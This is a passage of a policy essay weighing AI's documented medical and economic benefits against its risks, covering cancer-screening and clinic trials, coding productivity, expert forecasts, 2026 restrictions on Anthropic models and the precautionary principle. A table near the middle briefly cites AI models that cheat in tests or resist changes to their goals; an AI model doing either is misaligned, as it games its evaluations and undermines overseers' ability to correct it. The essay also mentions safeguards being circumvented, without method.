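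The share of all warnings that are wrong could differ from 4 in 88, because the review took its cases from critics' lists, not from a random sample of warnings, and in some cases scientists still didn't know whether the danger was real. The review does show that people often call a warning false without good evidence.

Unlike the case against superintelligence, the successful warnings also rested on mechanisms that people could check directly. Chemists could test in a laboratory how the gases broke down ozone, and then measure the loss in the atmosphere. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. Ehrlich had real data on population, but his conclusion depended on a judgment about how people would respond, which is also the weakest part of forecasts about AI.

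### When the response does the harm

Even when a warning is correct, the response to it can kill people. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three years earlier, the plant owner's engineers had calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 meters, far higher than the plant's defenses, but the owner ignored the warning. After the accident, Japan shut down all its other reactors.

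In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied the effects of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident. Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less heating, and more died in very cold weather. The economists estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600. They conclude that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

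Their estimate leaves out the risk of another meltdown if the reactors had kept running, which a full comparison would have to include. To justify 4,600 deaths, the shutdown would have had to prevent at least as many expected deaths from accidents. If another meltdown would have killed 10,000 people, its probability over those years would have had to be at least 46%.

### Nobody records an extinction

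Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but this record is weaker evidence against the next prediction than it seems, because only a species that survived could check it. Similarly, a hospital that surveyed only living patients would find a 100% survival rate, however dangerous its surgery was.

If people on each of 1,000 planets developed ten technologies, and each technology had a 20% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 107 planets would survive all ten. Historians on each of those planets could truthfully write that people had warned of extinction ten times and had been wrong each time. An eleventh technology with the same risk would kill everyone on about a fifth of the surviving planets, even if the historians had concluded from this record that it was safe.

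Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes, and whether our own survival should count as some evidence that past risks were low. But we can still learn from the historical record about disasters that leave survivors. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some of them to have killed a tenth or a third of humanity, and survivors would have recorded it. No invention has killed that many people. This is evidence that most inventions carry little risk of extinction, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that would cause no smaller disasters first, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of superintelligence.

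## How well the medical and economic benefits are established

Forecasters' track records aren't enough to determine how dangerous AI is. A government considering a restriction on AI also needs to know what benefits people would lose. Researchers have already measured some of these benefits, so the evidence for them should be firmer than the evidence for the risks.

The strength of the evidence for AI's medical and economic benefits depends on what the studies measured and how they were designed. The best evidence comes from randomized trials that measure the outcomes people ultimately care about, such as deaths. Many trials instead measure an intermediate result, such as the number of tumors found, which can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. A large randomized trial later showed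 that some of these drugs made patients more likely to die. Studies that compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't are usually weaker than randomized trials, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Breast cancer screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and radiologists are scarce. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard screening or to screening with a narrow AI program that only assessed mammograms. Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* explains that the program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which decided whether one radiologist or two would read it.

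*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93.

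That is 12% fewer, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The trial did not establish the claim in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, an article on the news site ecancer, that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

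The evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancer is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. That works out to about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of about 76. But only about 11 fewer cancers turned up in the AI group over the next two years.

Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have appeared later, and finding them early may save lives. But some tumors grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating those does her no good. The trial did not measure deaths, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind. AI did reduce the radiologists' workload, which is a benefit even if it saves no additional lives.

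### A general model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, treat most patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the AI system and 51 to work without it. As an officer typed notes during a visit, the model checked them and warned of possible mistakes.

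The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

These raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics, because one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so AI may have helped a little, but the trial didn't prove it.

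The officers' work clearly improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits, and the odds that they approved of the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to the same network of clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a very similar tool. From that study alone, one might have expected many more patients to recover.

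One reason they didn't is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, which left little room for improvement. Another is that officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only about 20% and ignored 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of these cases.

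Only six patients died during the trial, far too few to show whether AI saves lives. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Newer models might do better than GPT-4o. Clinics with lower standards might also benefit more, since the clinics in the trial already audited their staff regularly.

The model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so even a small benefit could be worth having. If it did prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, each cost about $8 to prevent, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. Officers in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

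### A drug designed by AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and then to design a drug, rentosertib, that targets it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* calls the drug notable because AI did both.

According to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF*, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main evidence of benefit was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 milliliters in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 in those who took the placebo.

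That is a promising result for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But with 71 patients in four groups, each average came from only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed it considerably. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development reports that the side effects that most often made patients stop treatment were liver damage and diarrhea.

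Insilico says its AI drug-discovery tools have cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a drug for testing to 13 months. The industry average is two and a half to four years. However, the company conceded in *AI Meets IPF* (2025) that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

### From code to finished software

Researchers have studied AI's economic effects most closely in software, and better performance on a task has often led to much smaller gains in the final result. In randomized experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) gave some of 4,867 developers an early assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, though given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

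Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through later generations of AI tools. They matched each developer who started using AI with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who used all three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

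| What they counted | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that developers were publishing more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

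The likeliest explanation for the gap is that people still have to review code and decide what to release. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if it can't replace it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI's output and human effort, which is low. If code and review matter equally and both start at 1, a standard formula with this elasticity is

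finished software = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code without more review raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If AI also took over the reviewing, this limit would disappear, so later gains need not be as small as today's.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests reviewers accepted, and it came close to the target in the tenth month.

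The pull requests got larger, which suggests that the company did not hit the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer handled about twice as many, and more reviewers approved the code without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, although some faults take longer than a few months to appear.

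He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after using AI, and also compared it with the output of developers whose AI use had not changed. They estimate that AI raised output by about 50%, so it may not account for the whole doubling. AI use was not randomized, and the company was unusually favorable to it, with no limits on use. Developers working on the company's older code gained very little. Other companies would therefore probably gain less.

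### National productivity

If AI were making whole countries much richer, workers would be producing more per hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That growth is healthy but not extraordinary, and AI may have had little to do with it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed found that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth, but that this explained little of the national increase.

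Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

The best sign of a larger effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker there grew 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. But productivity in this sector had been growing by 7.7% a year since 2010, so AI can't explain all of the latest growth.

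The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of national output. Even if AI caused the sector's entire six-point acceleration, that would add only about 0.4 percentage points to national growth.

Some of the gain may also come from building data centers and filling them with expensive chips. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds that output per hour has grown solidly in recent years, but that total factor productivity, which adjusts for the equipment and other resources workers have, has grown only modestly. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) similarly distinguishes growth that comes from investment in AI from wider gains from using it, and finds limited signs of those wider gains.

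These figures don't rule out a boom. In the 1990s, economists recognized a surge in productivity only when it was well under way. Companies may also need years to reorganize their work around AI, as they did with computers.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth differ greatly. According to the bank BMO, most private-sector economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated 1.8 points in November 2025, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 a few months later, a cut at least twice as large as the whole effect most of the economists expect. After ten years, an extra 0.2 points a year would make workers about 2% more productive, and an extra 1.8 points about 20%.

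### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered AI's benefits in its tenth survey wave, in June and July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the panel's median forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

| | Latest figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
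| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |
| World life satisfaction from 0 to 10, 2040 | 5.44 | About 5.5 | About 5.5 |

Rapid progress would therefore mean about 1.1 million fewer deaths a year from the three diseases. But many panelists doubted that drugs discovered by AI would be the main reason for lower death rates in the near term. People often die of these diseases because they are poor or have no good clinic nearby, and several panelists expected AI to help mainly by reducing poverty.

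A life expectancy of 95 in 2100 would be 16 years higher than in 2023, compared with a gain of 13 years for Americans over the previous 77 years. The median expert therefore expects rapid AI progress to lengthen American lives slightly more than medicine and public health did after the Second World War, which is far from Bostrom's 1,400 years.

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert also expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades. The median forecast for developing economies is close to 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists feared that companies would use robots to move factories back to rich countries, and that poor countries would lose the manufacturing that has usually driven their growth.

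National output leaves out much of what people get from free or cheap services, so the panel also forecast the average amount American chatbot users would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 by 2030 with rapid progress. A few heavy users can raise an average a lot. If nine people would each take $50 and a tenth person wanted $4,050, the average would be $450.

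The panelists nevertheless expected people to be about as satisfied with their lives as they are now. They pointed out that average life satisfaction worldwide hardly changed during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. If they are right, the case for accepting danger in exchange for wealth is weaker. The case based on health is less affected, because someone who lives ten more years at the same level of satisfaction has still gained those years.

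Nobody can check these forecasts for decades, and they rest on the same kind of judgment as the panel's forecasts of catastrophe. In the previous wave, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was four percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Since such a catastrophe would kill over 800 million people, those four points amount to at least 32 million expected deaths. If the number of lives saved each year from the three diseases rose steadily to 1.1 million in 2050, about 13 million people would have been saved by then.

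This accounting leaves out cancer, heart disease and everything else AI might help to cure, as well as catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. But someone who cites the panel's malaria forecasts and dismisses its catastrophe forecasts as guesswork needs a reason to trust only the first. One possible reason is that malaria death rates have a long statistical record. That record supports the forecast for slow AI progress better than the one for rapid progress, since no past decade included AI that could match the best humans at nearly everything.

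### Grading harms by the same standard

Sorting the evidence for harms in the same way puts them at similar levels.

| Type of evidence | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Measured results | Less work for radiologists, more accepted code | More than 1,000 recorded incidents |
| Measured steps toward a larger result | More cancers found, better clinical notes, greater lung capacity | AI models that cheat in tests or resist changes to their goals |
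| Forecasts | 1.1 million fewer deaths a year in 2050 | A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, with rapid progress |
| Conjectures | An end to aging | Extinction caused by a superintelligence |

A model that cheats in a test is indirect evidence of danger, much as a better clinical note is indirect evidence of lives saved. Fewer mistakes by Kenyan clinical officers did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures, and a cheating model may do little damage if people notice and correct it.

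Researchers can gather the missing evidence on benefits. They could follow the Swedish women for another ten years and count deaths, or give rentosertib to thousands of patients. They can't test the risk of extinction this way, because no one could run a trial in which some worlds build a superintelligence and others don't. It is therefore fair to expect trials from someone selling a drug, but the absence of a trial is little evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

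No treatment has ever stopped people from aging, and there is no theory for estimating the odds that one will. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities therefore applies equally to the probability of a 1,400-year life.

For AI to end aging, it would have to become good enough at biology, human aging would have to be stoppable, the treatments would have to be safe, and people would have to receive them. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four would be about 41%. An optimist could answer, as Yudkowsky does about catastrophe, that people underestimate the chance of each step and overlook other routes to the same result.

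Progress in AI makes both the medical benefits and the danger more plausible. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as an example of how AI already seems to be speeding up research. A machine that can solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians may also find cures that doctors have not found, but it may equally find ways around precautions that its makers thought were secure.

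## Which benefits a restriction would delay

Only the benefits that a restriction on AI would remove or delay count against it. If AI would save 100,000 patients next year, and programs that hospitals already use would save 90,000 of them, a rule that kept new models off the market would lead to at most 10,000 deaths that year. Counting all 100,000 against the rule would overstate the deaths at least tenfold.

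### What each restriction would leave alone

| | Tools already in use | New narrow medical systems | Discoveries that need stronger general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on release | Continue | Continue, unless the rule covers them | Arrive later, by as long as testing and repairs take |
| Pause on larger models | Continue | Continue | Wait until the pause ends |
| Ban on superintelligence | Continue | Mostly continue, though limits on chips could slow some | Wait as long as the ban lasts, if they need superintelligence |

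Conditions on release can be narrow. The rules in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and only if the company earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Swedish hospitals could keep using their mammogram program under such rules, and its maker could almost certainly release a better one.

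But even a released model may have its medical uses blocked. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, because the skills that help someone design a drug could also help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday health questions, but drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for their work. Anthropic accepted this delay in biology so that people in other fields could benefit sooner. It says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

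A pause on larger models would leave today's general models running, and people are still finding new uses for them. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a set of research tools that runs on Anthropic's existing models. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied how 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists could continue that work during a pause, but they would lose whatever the next models would have added.

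A ban on superintelligence would not take away any existing benefit, but enforcing it could affect medicine. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a laboratory that wanted hundreds of advanced chips to train a model of human proteins would be subject to the same inspections as everyone else.

The greatest harm a ban could do is further in the future. Some people who worry about AI risk also expect that, if things went well, hundreds of millions of AI researchers could join a field that now has tens of thousands of top human ones. Suppose these AIs would cure cancer in 2040, and people working alone would cure it in 2200. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a ban that lasted the whole time would lead to 1.6 billion more deaths, and a one-year pause would lead to 10 million more. Both dates are guesses. If people could find the cure by 2060 on their own, the ban would lead to 200 million more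 deaths.

### Can medicine be separated from frontier models?

If medical progress came mainly from narrow systems, governments could restrict frontier models with little harm to patients. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, said that most language models fail to master the nuances of biology, and that the future lies in building many narrow models for particular prediction problems. His company uses AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but he thinks predicting those shapes is perhaps one of 1,000 kinds of problems in drug discovery.

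In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues more broadly that complicated biology, poor data and bad incentives hold up cancer research more than a shortage of intelligence does. An article on the news site Transformer explains that AlphaFold could learn from protein structures biologists had already worked out, but no similar collection exists for cancer, and researchers can gather some of the data only as fast as people age. If this is right, the promise of a cancer cure is a weak reason to reject a pause. Javorsky works for an organization that has campaigned for a pause, and many of those who promise the cure work for companies that sell AI.

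The main reply is that general models now do much of the scientific work themselves, often by operating narrow tools. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which the company gave its model Mythos 5.1 free protein-design programs and asked it for proteins that would attach to 12 chosen targets. Finding such proteins is the first step in making many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. The model also rewrote the code of seven specialized biology models to run 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast.

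In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues looked for the same pattern in about 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized models. They found that scientists use general models for analysis, programming and writing, and specialized ones for predictions and data, with little overlap. Economists call such tools complements, because each makes the other more useful. A rule that restricted only general models could therefore slow work with specialized ones. However, a pause would not take away the general models in this study, which scientists already have.

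Separating medical work from dangerous work is harder still. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. A narrow model that excelled at designing viruses might be more dangerous than a chatbot, so a law that exempted all medical AI could exempt some of the systems it most needed to cover. It is easy to separate the two for a program that reads X-rays, but much harder for one that designs drugs.

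### What else holds up a cure

Codreanu and colleagues also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said the main obstacle in their research had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey recruited participants through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

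AI can help research even when it lengthens the backlog of untested ideas. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will probably find better ones among 100 than among 20. But it still gets only ten results, and stronger models that supply 1,000 ideas may not help it much more than 100 would.

This is one reason AI may not succeed in medicine as quickly as it has in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to make a new protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that robots can so far handle mostly chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

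After laboratory work, drugs are tested in patients. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that these trials would be more than a formality even if AI designed drugs that almost always worked, because trials, especially early ones, also teach researchers how a disease and a drug behave. An AI that designed better drugs would still need that knowledge. Scientists designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize it until December, after a trial with about 30,000 people.

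A finished drug also has to reach patients. Poverty and distant clinics already keep existing malaria and tuberculosis drugs from many people, and restricting frontier models would not delay those drugs. But a very capable AI might help with these problems too, by finding patients for trials, running factories more efficiently or raising incomes. A restriction would therefore delay fewer benefits than it would without these other obstacles, but it would still delay some.

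### The cost of a one-year delay

Suppose a treatment would save 120,000 lives a year, or 10,000 a month. Researchers could discover it in a year with a new model, but a restriction delays their access to the model by a year. If nothing else holds up the treatment, patients get it 12 months late, and 120,000 people die who would have lived.

Now suppose that eight years of trials follow the discovery. With the restriction, the treatment reaches patients after ten years instead of nine, because the trials can't begin until researchers have found it. The delay still leads to 120,000 deaths, even though AI's part is only a ninth of the total time. Those deaths lie further in the future, though, so there is more time to find another treatment or shorten the trials.

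The restriction does less harm if researchers can make progress without the new model, or if something else would have held up the trials anyway. For instance, doctors might need a blood test to identify suitable patients, and the test might not be ready until nine months after the discovery. The restriction would then delay the start of the trials by only three months.

| Situation | Delay to the treatment | Lives lost |
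|---|---|---|
| AI is the only bottleneck | 12 months | 120,000 |
| Eight years of trials follow the discovery | 12 months | 120,000, but eight years later |
| Researchers work half as fast with older models during the restriction | 6 months | 60,000 |
| The blood test holds up trials for nine months anyway | 3 months | 30,000 |
| The blood test holds up trials for a year or more anyway | None | None |

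All these figures assume that the new model would certainly lead to the treatment. If the chance were one in ten, the expected loss in the top row would be 12,000 lives.

### Faster approval for drugs, stricter tests for models

In an essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks governments to test frontier models more strictly while speeding up the approval of drugs that AI helps design. He says a drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process, partly because regulators assume most candidates will fail. He expects regulators to receive many more candidates because of AI, including better ones, and fears the present system would become backlogged.

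Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer predictions in place of some experiments. A program might predict which dose of a drug to try, or whether the drug is toxic, which could avoid tests on several animal species. Researchers might also compare treated patients with a simulated control group instead of recruiting a real one.

Cutting one year from the trials in the example would save 120,000 lives, as many as would be lost to the restriction. A government worried about both AI's risks and delayed treatments could therefore bring treatments forward by speeding up trials. More people would still die with the restriction than if the government sped up the trials without restricting AI.

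Faster approval has its own dangers. Amodei also hopes AI will help develop surrogate endpoints, which are intermediate results used in place of survival. One such result, a steadier heartbeat, misled doctors in the 1980s. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) recommends checking any model that companies use to support approval against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models, and watching for problems after a drug goes on sale.

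### Two restrictions from 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organizations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company wanted defenders to repair important programs before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

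The partners could also have had these benefits under a general release. The limit gave them a head start, which helps only if they use it to make repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. But Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and only 75 of them had patches by late May. Anthropic said many reports were recent and the people who write the patches were overloaded.

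The limit kept everyone outside the program from using the model to search their own software for flaws, or for anything else. Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, became publicly available in June. Nobody knows how many attacks the limit prevented. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right, the limit did little harm to outsiders and little to hinder attackers.

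The US government's order of June 12 was much blunter. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. After learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, the government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

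Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos in late June. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after users had been without it for almost three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order did not affect the company's other models. More than 300 security leaders signed an open letter complaining that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders.

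Users still lost some benefits after the order ended. Anthropic added a filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints about restrictions on coding and on basic biology questions.

The order may have prevented very little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the one sample attack in Amazon's report. Attackers could therefore have used those models instead. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government's letter had not explained its concern in detail. The government did gain a promise of earlier access to test future models, which it might have obtained without a suspension.

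The US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos stopped people from using these two finished models but let companies keep training new ones, although *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that the pause AI safety experts had wanted might have begun. The order probably did little to delay new drugs, because Fable 5 was already sending almost all biology questions to a weaker model.

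## Who should have to prove what before a product is restricted

When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, it did not have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous. A drug company, however, has to persuade US regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Any rule for restricting AI has to specify who must prove what, and how strong the proof must be.

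Courts require more proof in some disputes than in others. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the crime. In most civil suits, the person suing only has to show that their claim is more likely true than false.

How strict a rule is depends on what must be proved as well as who must prove it. A law could require AI companies to prove only that they ran certain tests, which is much easier than proving that a model is safe. A law that put the burden of proof on the government could still be very strict if the government only had to show a 5% chance of disaster to block a model. Such a law would block more models than one that made companies show their models were probably safe.

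Documented harms are easier to prove than predicted ones. If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, a court can read the conversation, but officials who fear that next year's model will help someone make a virus have to rely on tests and expert opinion.

### Two forms of precaution

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments adopted the best-known version at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The same idea can be applied to AI. For instance, a government need not wait for proof that a model could help terrorists before it pays for better screening of synthetic DNA, but it does have to consider whether the screening is cost-effective.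 The Rio declaration leaves open who bears the burden of proof.

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed a statement endorsing this version at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin. They did not mention costs, and they applied the rule to any threat to health or the environment, serious or not. Some advocates go further and would forbid a risky activity until scientists have shown it will do no damage.

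Nobody can meet that last standard by testing. If a model gets through 3,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries (3 ÷ 3,000). Showing that it fails less than once in a million tries would take 3 million tests without a failure, and the result would cover only situations like those tested. For a superintelligence, this version of the principle amounts to a ban, at least until someone finds another kind of evidence.

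The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids restricting a product as well as allowing it. A regulator who may never risk harming patients can't approve a cancer drug that might be toxic, but she can't refuse it either, because patients might die without it.

The strong principle would have created the same problem for the agreement to phase out gases that destroy ozone, because the agreement's supporters would first have had to prove that replacing the gases was safe. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some warm the planet. They could also be many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigerators in poorer countries.

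Supporters can avoid this problem by limiting the principle to one kind of harm. If it covers only extinction, a regulator who delays a cure doesn't violate it, however many patients die. But the restriction itself must then carry no risk of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably raise that risk.

### Permission by default

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, wants the opposite default, which he calls permissionless innovation. People would be free to try a new technology unless someone made a good case that it would do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor lean toward this view because they think a government that restricts people owes them reasons they can accept.

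Thierer's main reason, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), is that people learn by trial and error. Engineers discover many of a product's faults only when people use it, so a law that keeps it off the market until every fault is found also stops engineers from finding them. Officials who write rules in advance may miss the problems that turn out to matter, and they rarely revisit old rules. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68% of its regulations.

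Under his approach, injured people could still sue and regulators could still recall products. He thinks these remedies usually harm innovation less than requiring permission first.

In Europe, an industry group has promoted a similar "innovation principle" since 2013. Its weak form only requires officials to count the benefits that a rule would delay or prevent. Some American supporters go further and argue that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. That argument is reasonable for a program that helps radiologists find tumors. But an end to aging is as speculative as extinction, so it can't count as a concrete benefit.

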